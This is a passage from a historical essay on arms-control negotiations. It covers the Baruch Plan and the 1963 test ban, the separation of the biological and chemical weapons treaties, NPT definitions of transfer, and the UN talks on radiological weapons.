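Many historians think that both governments were soon negotiating for show. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw on their work, conclude that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and kept negotiating for propaganda. Truman had decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch's team wanted Moscow to take the blame for a failure. It preferred no deal to further concessions because it expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Williams quotes Baruch as saying, "We've got it and they haven't." The historian Shane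 Maddock calls the plan an obvious propaganda ploy from the start. Others see a mixture of motives, including Baruch's vanity, his wish to protect private industry and a real concern to limit the damage if Moscow cheated.

Historians also believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept Gromyko's plan, which would make the three-month deadline a joker. They think it wanted the propaganda and perhaps information about the American programme. The evidence is thinner here. Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay recorded that in one private talk in October 1946, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told him that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Both accounts fit with Stalin's conduct, because he was fully committed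 to the Soviet bomb after August 1945.

Propaganda may still have been more a result of the deadlock than its cause. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have produced a treaty. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown foreigners where to attack the Soviet programme, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that openness would weaken their hold on power. Washington thought it needed the bomb to defend Europe. Relations were also worsening over Iran, Turkey, eastern Europe and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an even bargain would have been easier to reach if the two countries had been equal in both atomic and conventional arms.

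It isn't clear whether a different order of duties would have helped. After talking to Sobolev, Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade Moscow to accept inspection. If he was right, Moscow objected to inspection itself, not just to the order of the stages. But nobody tested this, since American officials never considered concessions on the staged transition and the Soviet delegation didn't change its position either. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes Oppenheimer's verdict that the Baruch Plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Oppenheimer considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation, but he didn't think Americans should treat it as the whole explanation.

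### Dividing a concession into steps

Suppose that two rivals, A and B, can each make a concession that leaves it 4 points worse off and the other 6 points better off. If both concede, each ends up 2 points better off. But if A concedes first and B then does nothing, A loses 4 points and B gains 6. B does better by cheating, and A can see this, so A never starts.

If each concession is divided into four equal parts, giving one part lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 1.5. A gives one part, B gives one in return, and they continue in turn. The table shows each side's total gain or loss so far.

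| Round | A after giving its part | B after receiving it | Both after B's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +3 | +2 |

A can now lose at most 1, which happens if B walks away after A's first step. B is never worse off than when it started. If either side is unsure about the other's intentions, it can find out by risking a quarter of the original loss.

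The last step is still a problem. After A gives its fourth part, B has 3. B can stop there and keep all 3, or give up 1 to finish the deal and end with 2. B will stop because it has nothing more to gain from A. A can foresee this and will withhold its fourth part, since it is better off with the 1.5 it has than with 0.5. The third round then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. If both sides think this far ahead, the exchange never starts.

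The prospect of future cooperation with A prevents this, because cheating would end it. B will complete its side of the exchange if it expects that cooperation to be worth more than the 1 it would save by cheating. If further exchanges of the same size might follow, each worth a net 0.5 to B, then B must expect more than two of them on average. This means that after each exchange, the chance of another must be greater than two in three. A government might also value its reputation with other states or fear that a cheated rival would start an arms race, and either concern would help outweigh the 1.

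The negotiators of 1946 had few of these advantages. Both proposed orders came close to the undivided bargain, with Moscow going first in Baruch's and Washington going first in Gromyko's. Some Soviet concessions were hard to divide, because once surveyors had found a secret plant, its location could not be made secret again. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs last, after it had learned most of what it wanted to know, and neither government expected much future cooperation. Storing bomb material in bars, as Bush and Groves had suggested, was the kind of small step the example supports. It required little sacrifice and could be undone, and inspectors could later have confirmed it.

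Dividing a bargain into stages also doesn't help if one side doesn't want it. If inspection is a loss of 7 for the Soviet Union and American disarmament is still a gain of only 6, Moscow loses by completing the exchange, however many steps there are. Evangelista found this deadlock in the 1955 talks, although he thought the unwilling side was the United States.

### The test ban of 1963

In the test-ban talks that began in 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union again disagreed over inspectors. Instruments outside a country could detect nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space. But seismographs could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three visits a year and the United States was asking for seven.

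In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on banning underground nuclear tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the testing country. It doesn't provide for inspectors, because each side could watch for violations with its own instruments.

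The treaty also avoided the problem of who goes first. All three governments' obligations began on the same day in October 1963, and none of them had to give up a weapon or open a secret site. If one resumed testing in the air, the others would soon know and could do the same, so none ever risked much by complying a little longer than its rivals.

The three governments stopped adding to the radioactive fallout that had alarmed people around the world, but they did not stop developing weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before it. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. With less fallout to worry about, the public probably put less pressure on governments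 to ban underground tests too. A treaty banning them did not open for signature until 1996, and it is still not in force.

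## Separating or joining categories of weapons: biological and chemical arms

Three governments got the 1963 test ban quickly by leaving the harder part, underground explosions, for later. Governments faced a similar choice over poison gas and germ weapons between 1966 and 1993. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of these weapons in war. The next step was to ban possession, and governments disagreed about whether to cover both kinds of weapon in one treaty or start with germ weapons. They also disagreed about tear gas and herbicides, which the United States thought the Protocol did not cover.

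### Hungary's resolution of 1966

In 1966 American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and the United States still had not joined the Protocol. On 7 November Hungary, a Soviet ally, proposed a resolution in the First Committee of the General Assembly. It demanded that all states comply with the Protocol and declared that using chemical and bacteriological weapons to destroy people "and the means of their existence" was an international crime. It did not name the United States, but "the means of their existence" could easily apply to the spraying of crops.

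The UN General Assembly's *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1966), the committee's report, records how other delegations softened the text. Eight African states persuaded Hungary to deplore such use instead of calling it a crime, and to invite all states to join the Protocol. Canada, Italy, Britain and the United States then proposed replacing the passage deploring use with a general call to observe the Protocol's "principles and objectives". Just over fifty delegations voted for this change, and thirty-four, including the Soviet bloc and many African and Arab states, voted against. The committee then approved the amended text with no votes against. The text did not settle whether the Protocol covered tear gas.

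The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 5 December by 91 votes to none, with four abstentions. According to the UN General Assembly's *1484th Plenary Meeting* (1966), the American delegate, James Nabrit, complained that some states had used the issue "mainly for propaganda attacks against my Government". He argued that the Protocol did not forbid armies to use the gases police used against rioters, or the weedkillers farmers used in the United States and the Soviet Union. The Hungarian delegate replied that all gases were poisonous to some degree and that civilians in South-East Asia were dying from them.

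Hungary was surely trying to embarrass Washington, but it also raised a real legal question, and its acceptance of the African changes suggests that it wanted a text that would pass. Tuzmukhamedov also credits the resolution with taking chemical and biological weapons out of the talks on general and complete disarmament, where the subject had made no progress. Neither side had emphasized this effect.

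### Britain's proposal to take germ weapons first

On 16 July 1968 Fred Mulley, the British minister for disarmament, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva that the Protocol was inadequate and that states should add to it. On 6 August he submitted a paper proposing a separate treaty on biological weapons. The government explained its reasons in a White Paper, reproduced in *A Chronology of Events Relating to Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie, 2007). Going beyond the Protocol seemed harder for chemical weapons, and international opinion on them was less clear. Mulley therefore suggested that the UN Secretary-General commission a report on chemical weapons while negotiators worked on biological ones. The General Assembly supported the idea of a report but extended it to biological weapons, which joined the two subjects again.

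The United States later made a fuller argument for separation, according to the US State Department's history of the convention. It argued that armies had used gas in modern wars, and that many states kept stocks to deter others or to retaliate. These states would not give up their stocks without reliable assurance that their rivals had done the same. Biological weapons were easier to deal with, the United States said, so a ban on them should not wait for a solution to the chemical problem.

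The full draft that Britain introduced on 10 July 1969 would have banned the use of biological weapons in all circumstances, along with their production and research aimed at producing them. A party that believed someone had attacked it with such weapons could have complained to the Secretary-General. A companion Security Council resolution would have authorised him in advance to investigate at once, so that no permanent member could veto an investigation.

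The treaty would have required little of Britain, which had dumped an old stockpile of chemical munitions at sea in the 1950s and stated in 1970 that it had no biological weapons. Separating biological from chemical weapons also let Britain lead on the former without quarrelling with the United States over tear gas. In 1930 the British government had held that the Protocol covered tear gas. On 6 August 1969 its chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged Mulley to say so again, adding that this need not lose Britain any support for the biological treaty. Six days later, police in Northern Ireland used CS, a tear gas, for the first time. In September a cabinet committee rejected Mulley's recommendation to restate the 1930 position.

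This is only suggestive evidence of a motive, because Mulley had proposed the split a year before these discussions. Britain also does not seem to have been acting for Washington. In July 1969 the American delegate, James Leonard, said his government was "not clear in our own minds" about whether a separate biological treaty was desirable.

### The Soviet draft of September 1969

The Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, rejected the British plan that same month. He argued that treating biological weapons separately would postpone a complete ban on chemical weapons indefinitely and might even speed up a chemical arms race. Soviet delegates also pointed out that the Protocol and the Assembly's resolutions had always dealt with the two together. On 19 September the Soviet Union and eight allies submitted a rival draft covering both.

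| | British draft, July 1969 | Soviet-bloc draft, September 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Biological | Chemical and biological | Biological, and toxins |
| Express ban on use | Yes | No | No |
| Complaints | To the Secretary-General if about use, otherwise to the Security Council | None; parties consult one another | To the Security Council |
| Destruction of stocks | Within three months | Deadline left blank | Within nine months |
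| Chemical weapons | Parties negotiate stronger limits on use | Banned | Parties negotiate a ban on development, production and stockpiling |
| Who must ratify | Left open | All permanent members of the Security Council, among others | Twenty-two states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |

Moscow had good political reasons to keep biological and chemical weapons joined. As long as governments were discussing chemical weapons, they would also discuss Vietnam. The Soviet draft would have required the United States to destroy the gas it kept for retaliation, with no way to check that the Soviet Union had done the same. According to a press report of August 1969, NATO believed that the Soviet Union had at least 350,000 tons of chemical munitions. If that was even roughly right, Moscow would have given up a great deal by complying or gained a great advantage by cheating.

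The Soviet draft could have been a joker, a proposal meant to be refused. Its lack of inspections would have made refusal likely, and any permanent member could have stopped the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it (last row of the table). But many non-aligned governments also favoured a single treaty, and they had no American or Soviet arsenal to protect, so the idea was not just a Soviet tactic.

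### Nixon's renunciation

By 1969 the US Army's chemical and biological programmes were drawing criticism at home. Nerve gas from a test in Utah had killed sheep in 1968, and a leak at a base on Okinawa injured 24 Americans the following year. In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird warned Henry Kissinger that the administration would come under "increasing fire" and asked for a review. Laird told a staff meeting in August that he wanted to stop using the combined term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because he thought it put the department "on the defensive much more than we have to be". A week later the Senate voted 91 to 0 to restrict how the military tested, stored and transported these weapons.

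On 25 November President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons and would do only defensive research. It would keep its chemical weapons for retaliation, but it would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. He also endorsed the principles of the British draft. Under a secret directive issued the same day, officials were to stop using the combined term for the two categories, as Laird had wanted. The directive also exempted tear gas and herbicides, both in use in Vietnam, from the promise not to use chemical weapons first.

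Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, considers Nixon's exact reasons unclear but suggests several. The armed forces doubted that germ weapons were of much use. Giving them up partly satisfied the critics while leaving tear gas and herbicides available for Vietnam. Cheap weapons of mass destruction would also help weak countries more than strong ones. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department official, argued in October 1969 that if such weapons spread, the United States and the Soviet Union would both lose part of the advantage they had from nuclear and conventional arms. These reasons are compatible, and the last would have appealed to Soviet leaders too.

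Toxins did not clearly belong to either category. They are poisons that living things produce. They act like chemicals, but manufacturers usually make them by biological processes. Nixon's announcement did not mention them. After members of Congress complained, he extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970, and the eventual treaty covered them too.

### The vote on tear gas and herbicides

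Sweden and eleven other states, most of them non-aligned, insisted on addressing the Vietnam question. In August 1969 they had proposed a General Assembly declaration that existing international law forbade the use in war of any chemical for its "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". This wording covered tear gas and herbicides without naming either.

The State Department considered the Swedish text a more serious problem than the Soviet one, according to a cable attached to *CBW Resolutions at the UN* (Guhin 1969), a staff memorandum to Kissinger. A large majority for the Swedish text would weaken "our legal defense of even limited uses of tear gas and herbicides". American diplomats were to ask the Swedes to withdraw it and to tell friendly delegations that the Assembly should not declare a rule of customary law that a major power rejected. The United States hoped to sideline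 the Soviet resolution with a Canadian one that would send all the proposals to Geneva without choosing between them.

The Swedish text came to a vote on 16 December as resolution 2603 A. Eighty states voted for it, 36 abstained, and the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it. The Assembly passed resolution 2603 B the same day by 120 votes to none, with one abstention, according to the United Nations table of votes.

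The Swedish reading had fairly strong historical support. Philip Noel-Baker, who had been in Geneva during the 1925 talks, wrote to *The Times* that everyone there had agreed to abolish every kind of chemical and biological weapon. He added that only the American delegate had objected when Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas. But the 36 abstentions made it hard to claim that the Assembly was only stating "generally recognised rules". Some of the states that abstained may have agreed with the rule but doubted the method. The Dutch delegate had warned the First Committee against any step that might weaken the Protocol's authority or discourage other states from joining it.

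The vote did not change American policy, but the dispute delayed the biological treaty. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate in August 1972, and the Foreign Relations Committee held it back until the government had settled its position on tear gas and herbicides under the Protocol. The Senate approved both the treaty and the Protocol in December 1974. The treaty needed American ratification to take effect, so the dispute over an issue its negotiators had deliberately left out was a large part of why it did not enter into force until March 1975.

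### The Soviet reversal

The Soviet bloc defended its joint draft throughout 1970 and again when the Geneva committee met early in 1971. Then, on 30 March, it introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. In a memorandum written that day, *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva* (Office of the Historian), White House staff noted that the new draft seemed, on first reading, very similar to the British one.

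Wright suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have convinced Moscow that Washington was now willing to negotiate. That may be part of the explanation, but the Soviet government took sixteen months to respond and put forward a revised joint draft in the meantime. It also responded before the Americans began destroying their biological weapons in July 1971.

The date suggests that the reversal was part of a broader political decision. The Soviet Communist Party opened its 24th congress on 30 March, and party leader Leonid Brezhnev used it to announce a programme of better relations with the West. A treaty on germ weapons was one of the easier agreements to reach, because Britain had already done much of the drafting and the United States backed its approach. The reversal also meant giving up a popular position. Kissinger, in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, told Nixon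 that the non-aligned countries widely supported a single treaty. Moscow would have done better to keep its old draft if it had wanted only to embarrass the United States.

Another possible explanation is that Soviet leaders accepted the treaty because they meant to break it. Their later conduct makes this plausible, but it does not explain why they changed position, since the joint draft had no inspections either and they could have cheated under that too. The biological treaty did leave the Soviet chemical arsenal legal, which was an advantage for a government planning to keep all its options. Without fuller Soviet records, the wish for better relations with the West seems the best supported of these explanations, though the soldiers and scientists who had to approve the treaty may have had other reasons.

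### How the two superpowers rewrote the British draft

The American and Soviet delegates needed only four months to agree on the identical drafts of 5 August 1971. Britain had proposed the treaty but was now asking for amendments, and two of its main provisions were missing from the drafts.

The first was the express ban on use. Some delegates argued that repeating the Protocol's promise would make the Protocol look less important. The British ambassador, Henry Hainworth, called this "totally unconvincing", according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*. He pointed out that the new text left in place Protocol reservations allowing retaliation in kind. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also regretted the loss of the ban on use. The final text partly met the objection by adding that parties would "never in any circumstances" develop or keep biological weapons. Later conferences of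 the parties declared that using them would violate the convention.

The other, more serious loss was the Secretary-General's role in investigating complaints. A state that suspected a violation had to go to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto an investigation of itself. The convention had no inspectors, although other agreements of the period provided for some form of checking, such as the inspections of civilian nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

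France was the only state to abstain when the Assembly approved the convention. Its delegate called the text a first step towards "disarmament without control". He complained that governments were banning the manufacture of weapons they were unlikely to use, and that only a few rich states had their own means of detecting violations. France passed a domestic law against biological weapons in 1972 but did not join the convention until 1984. China, which had taken no part in the negotiations, called the convention a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons.

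### The cost of a treaty without inspectors

The convention got rid of weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. Lele (2025) counts 189 parties in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*. But the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary states, expanded its biological weapons programme in the 1970s, partly under the cover of civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

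Separation alone does not explain this. The Soviet draft, which covered both chemical and biological weapons, also provided for no inspections, and its complaints procedure was worse than the one in Britain's biological draft. Inspectors would also have struggled to detect a secret germ weapons programme, because laboratories use much of the same equipment for vaccines.

Separation did make it easier to do without inspectors. In November 1969 the State Department called the Soviet joint draft "seriously defective", chiefly because it had no verification. Less than two years later the United States co-sponsored a treaty that also lacked verification, because it expected to lose little if someone cheated with a weapon of doubtful military value. Nixon had said as much in 1969, when he promised that giving up biological weapons would not leave the country open to surprise, because its intelligence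 agencies would keep watch. The case for treating biological weapons as the easy category depended on other states also finding them of little use, and the Soviet government evidently did not.

A single treaty covering both kinds of weapons would probably have needed inspections to satisfy the United States, and these could have covered laboratories as well as chemical plants. The treaty would have been stronger, but governments might have waited two decades for it. In the meantime, the Soviet biological weapons programme would have been legal, and the United States could have restarted its own.

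### Whether separation delayed the chemical ban

Governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological one, and it entered into force in 1997. On its face, this delay seems to support Roshchin's warning of indefinite postponement. British ministers had played that warning down. When an MP asked about chemical weapons in April 1971, the minister Joseph Godber replied, according to Hansard, that there was "no question of derogation" and that he hoped progress on germ weapons would lead to progress on gas.

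Article IX of the convention required parties to negotiate in good faith towards an early ban on making and storing chemical weapons. Britain's 1969 draft had required them only to negotiate stronger limits on using such weapons. The Soviet Union and the non-aligned states had been pressing for a full ban, so their resistance to separating the two categories may have helped to strengthen this promise. It had no deadline, however, and no state lost anything by failing to keep it.

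Nixon and Brezhnev announced in 1974 that they would seek a joint initiative on chemical weapons, and American and Soviet negotiators began meeting in Geneva in August 1976. Wright records that by August 1979 they broadly agreed on which chemicals to cover and how to check compliance, including by on-site inspection. This progress suggests that separating biological from chemical weapons had not removed the pressure for a chemical ban. The talks broke down in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

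Negotiators then spent much of the next decade on inspections. In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty under which inspectors could visit almost any suspected site at short notice, and Moscow did not accept such inspections until 1987. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians made a ban more urgent, and the end of the Cold War removed much of the remaining resistance. None of these obstacles came from the decision to deal with germ weapons first, and they would have delayed a joint treaty as well.

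Roshchin's second prediction, of a faster chemical arms race, fits the American record poorly. The United States made no chemical weapons from 1969 until December 1987. The Soviet Union kept its large arsenal and went on producing, so any arms race in those years was mostly one-sided.

The warning that separation would weaken pressure for a chemical ban is harder to judge. Governments that had just banned biological weapons could point to that success when critics asked about chemical ones, and the United States no longer had to defend a combined programme. But the Soviet Union, which had predicted the delay, helped prolong it by resisting intrusive inspection for years. The record supports at most the conclusion that separation made the wait for a chemical ban easier to tolerate.

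The long wait also produced a better treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate. The biological convention still lacks one, although its parties tried to add one in the 1990s. The chemical treaty also settled part of the dispute that Hungary had started in 1966. It forbids the use of tear gas as a method of warfare and lets police use it, but it mentions herbicides only in its preamble.

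## Definitions drawn around a rival's programme

Once governments have chosen a category of weapon to negotiate, they still have to define it. A few words about who receives a weapon, how it does harm or where its owner deploys it can cover a rival's programme and exclude the drafter's own, without naming anyone. Other states may then propose a wider definition because the first one misses a real danger, or because they would be happy to see the talks fail.

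### What counts as transferring a nuclear weapon

The United States began stationing nuclear bombs in western Europe in 1954, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025). The warheads stayed under American control, but allied forces trained to deliver some of them in a war. In the early 1960s Washington went further and promoted the multilateral nuclear force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries. A council of the participating states would have controlled the fleet, with the United States keeping a veto over firing. Supporters in the State Department argued that a share in the force would make West Germany less likely to build its own bomb.

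Moscow wanted a nuclear non-proliferation treaty that would rule out the fleet. McDonnell finds that Moscow and Washington each had particular countries in mind. In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, opened with terms that would have removed nuclear weapons from both German states. In February 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that his government was worried about Germany, and Rusk replied that the United States was mainly worried about China.

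They also disagreed about what "proliferation" meant. President Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that proliferation happened when a non-nuclear state acquired its own nuclear force, or could fire nuclear weapons without the agreement of an existing nuclear power. By that definition, the fleet did not count as proliferation as long as the United States kept its veto. The Soviet draft treaty of September 1965 banned indirect as well as direct transfer, and Moscow counted transfer through a military alliance as indirect. Read strictly, the ban could also have covered the American bombs already in Europe.

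In July 1966 the American negotiator Adrian Fisher privately offered a text to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin. Washington had left out the words "or any group of governments". According to Timerbaev (1999), *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, Fisher was instructed to say only that he was looking for simple wording if Roshchin asked why, and then to watch his reaction. Roshchin noticed the omission and said the text could not be a basis for negotiations. Roland Timerbaev was on the Soviet team that worked through successive versions in a New York hotel the following autumn.

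| Text, 1966 | To whom nuclear powers may not transfer weapons | Effect on the NATO fleet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, July | Any state without nuclear weapons | Left open | Moscow refused |
| Joint working group, September | Such states, singly or collectively with other members of an alliance | Barred, with alliances mentioned | Johnson refused |
| American, October | Such states, singly or through membership of an alliance | Possibly left open, because "collectively" had gone | Moscow refused |
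| Joint working group, December | "Any recipient whatsoever" | Barred, with no mention of alliances | Both accepted |

Johnson turned down the September text at Camp David because he wanted to consult NATO before committing himself. The successful phrase apparently came from Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser. It gave Moscow what it wanted without singling out West Germany in the text. In November the Soviet government stopped insisting on an explicit reference to alliances, since the new wording covered every possible case.

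Timerbaev says the main Soviet objectives in the talks were to prevent the fleet and deny West Germany access to nuclear weapons. His account is good evidence because he is proud of the treaty and had no reason to make its purpose look narrower than it was. Moscow achieved both aims, but Washington gave up less than it might seem, because Johnson had quietly withdrawn his support for the fleet by the end of 1964. He later said he had backed it only because he thought Kennedy and Congress did. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had meanwhile set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where allied defence ministers discussed nuclear plans, so West Germany could take part in those discussions without being given ships.

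The definition that ruled out the fleet left both drafters' existing practices alone. In April 1967 the United States gave Moscow its reading of the agreed articles. On that reading, they covered bombs and warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carried them, and they allowed consultation within NATO and American-controlled weapons on allied soil. A future united Europe could also inherit the British or French arsenal. Roshchin replied that the Soviet Union would not be bound by a one-sided interpretation, but his only specific objection was to the part about a united Europe. Timerbaev explains that Moscow accepted American weapons on allied territory partly because it could use the same argument for placing its own in Warsaw Pact countries.

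Moscow's demand still addressed a real danger. In September 1966 Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow reminded him that earlier American statements had not ruled out an independent right for a united Europe to fire nuclear weapons, so the veto that made the fleet harmless might not have been permanent. Papers that the Soviet Foreign Ministry prepared for the party leadership listed about ten countries that could soon start making nuclear weapons and called West Germany especially dangerous. Because these papers were internal, they are better evidence of Soviet fears than speeches in Geneva. The State Department's view that the fleet would have kept West Germany content was also reasonable, but it was never tested because the fleet was never built.

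Other clauses affected states that had taken no part in these private talks. The treaty bans "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, because an explosive for digging canals works like a bomb. Brazil and India wanted to be free to develop such devices for peaceful purposes, but none of those who doubted the similarity could show a technical difference. The Soviet draft of 1965 would also have banned preparing to make nuclear weapons. Sweden, which had done weapons research until the early 1960s, was unenthusiastic, and its delegate Alva Myrdal pointed out that a country could take many early decisions before it was clearly making a bomb. The final treaty bans manufacture but doesn't mention preparation.

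### The disarmament duty in Article VI

All these definitions concerned new owners of nuclear weapons, but the non-aligned states wanted the treaty to cover existing owners as well. According to the UN General Assembly record, a delegate to the First Committee asked in 1965 that the disarmament idea in a draft's preamble also appear in an article, "even if only in broad terms". The identical drafts that the superpowers submitted in August 1967 still had no such article. Mexico proposed one in September, and the revised draft of January 1968 included a duty to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

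A US State Department history lists amendments to the January draft from Brazil, Italy, Nigeria, Romania, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt), among others. Sweden got two small changes into what became Article VI, one specifying that the arms race was to end "at an early date" and the other that the disarmament was to be nuclear.

The superpowers compromised on the wording but resisted fixed steps. Gromyko privately doubted whether there would be a treaty if the other states insisted on a halt to producing nuclear material. The non-aligned states secured a duty to negotiate that specified no particular reduction, and regular conferences where they could complain about the results. Cameron, drawing on Matthew Harries's work, suggests that the article also helped governments at home, because they could present the treaty as a positive policy of peace rather than as acceptance of second-class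 status.

In 1968 five states owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, so a treaty that dealt only with future owners would not have limited those arsenals. This amendment was not an attempt to spoil the treaty. Several of the states that wanted the treaty to do more, including Sweden, Mexico and Nigeria, then joined it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, and West Germany ratified it in 1975. Neither definition has settled the argument. The 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee later called on the nuclear powers to "fully implement their obligations" (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

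In April 2015 Russia accused NATO of violating Articles I and II by training servicemen from non-nuclear states to use American weapons (Alberque 2017). *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Nautilus Institute, 2026) indicates that lawyers still disagree about this. Timerbaev calls the stationing of such weapons an anachronism but strictly legal, which weakens the Russian case. Russia's interest had changed by then, because it had brought all its own nuclear weapons home by 1992 and a strict reading of the ban would not have restricted it. In 2023 it announced that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, and defended this by pointing to NATO's practice.

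### Radiological weapons and attacks on reactors

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A United Nations commission listed such weapons as weapons of mass destruction in 1948, and the General Assembly took up the subject in 1969 on Malta's initiative. The UN yearbook for 1985 notes that no such weapons were known to exist (United Nations, 1985).

The superpowers took up this narrow subject after a dispute over a much broader one, a 1975 Soviet proposal to ban all new weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet draft left the definition of such weapons to later negotiation. *New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) reports that Soviet delegates suggested ray weapons, infrasound and genetic weapons as possible examples. Western governments refused to ban unspecified future inventions and offered to deal with particular weapons as they appeared. In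 March 1978 the Soviet bloc named one, the neutron weapon, a small nuclear warhead that kills mainly by radiation. The United States was then developing such a weapon for use in Europe, so the definition closely matched an American programme.

On 9 July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint outline for a treaty solely on radiological weapons. The Soviet delegate told the Committee on Disarmament that it followed a meeting between Brezhnev and President Carter. The outline banned the development, production, stockpiling and use of radiological weapons, but it excluded nuclear explosives, including neutron weapons. The version under negotiation in 1983 defined a radiological weapon as a device "specifically designed to employ radioactive material by disseminating it" that caused harm through the radiation from the material's decay. The requirement that the harm come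 from decay excluded nuclear arsenals, and the requirement of specific design excluded an ordinary bomb dropped on a reactor.

In 1980 Sweden suggested that the treaty should cover deliberate damage to nuclear installations, and in 1981 it proposed a ban on attacking civilian ones. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak research reactor near Baghdad. Some governments thought the raid proved Sweden's point, but it also made the proposal harder to discuss, because any clause on the subject now looked like a judgement on Israel. Other delegations had already objected that the amendment would enlarge the treaty and prolong the talks.

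Negotiators tried splitting the subject in 1982, although most of them still wanted a link between the two parts. Japan suggested an optional protocol on attacks, and Sweden a treaty with two protocols. A group that met in 1983 to discuss attacks then had to decide which facilities to protect. Zaleski lists five suggestions:

- all nuclear facilities
- all those in developing countries without nuclear weapons
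- civilian facilities only
- civilian facilities above a certain size
- facilities under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons

Each suggestion would have protected a different set of countries. Limiting protection to safeguarded facilities would have covered Iraq's Osirak reactor but not Israel's reactor at Dimona, which was not under safeguards. Protecting every facility would have covered the superpowers' own weapons plants, which were obvious targets in a nuclear war.

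In 1984 Sweden proposed a ban on the hostile release of radioactive material by any method, which would cover both radiological weapons and attacks on nuclear facilities. Many delegations thought this the best framework, while others warned that combining the two issues could block agreement on both. The negotiating committee combined them again, separated them again in 1987, and in 1988 had to consider the dumping of nuclear waste as well. By 1992 it had an advanced draft on radiological weapons but still no agreement on scope or definitions. The committee asked for guidance on how to organise its work, and the Conference on Disarmament never re-established it.

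No one gained much from the joint text banning radiological weapons, and as far as anyone could tell, it would have required its sponsors to give up little. However, the European Leadership Network points out that governments kept their radiological research secret, so other delegations could not judge how much the ban was worth. Some therefore gave it a low priority. Zaleski adds that armies had little use for a weapon that works slowly and contaminates ground their own troops need to cross.

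Those military drawbacks are the best argument for Sweden's definition. If states were unlikely to build radiological weapons, war was more likely to spread radioactive material through an attack on a reactor, and a large power reactor holds far more of it than a bomb could carry. A 1977 protocol already gave nuclear power stations some protection under the laws of war, but it did not cover research reactors such as Osirak, and many military powers had not joined it. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power station in 2022, and fighting nearby has repeatedly cut its outside power supply. Sweden may have prevented a treaty on radiological weapons, but that treaty would not have covered attacks on reactors, which were the more likely danger.

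### The American text of 2023

The United States brought radiological weapons back to the General Assembly in 2023, proposing a resolution and seeking something narrower than its 1979 text. The UN General Assembly's *Radiological weapons* (2023) asks all states not to use such weapons or develop, produce or stockpile material for them. But it urges the Conference on Disarmament to start with a treaty against use by states. It also emphasises that radiological weapons are "distinct and separate" from nuclear ones.

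Iran proposed to put development, production and stockpiling back into the planned treaty. The First Committee rejected its amendments by 60 to 15, with 78 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*. The United States and many co-sponsors had said they would withdraw their support if the amendments passed. Latvia, speaking for a group of them, argued that a ban on use alone would avoid the difficulties of a wider negotiation, which was a fair point given the experience of 1980 to 1992.

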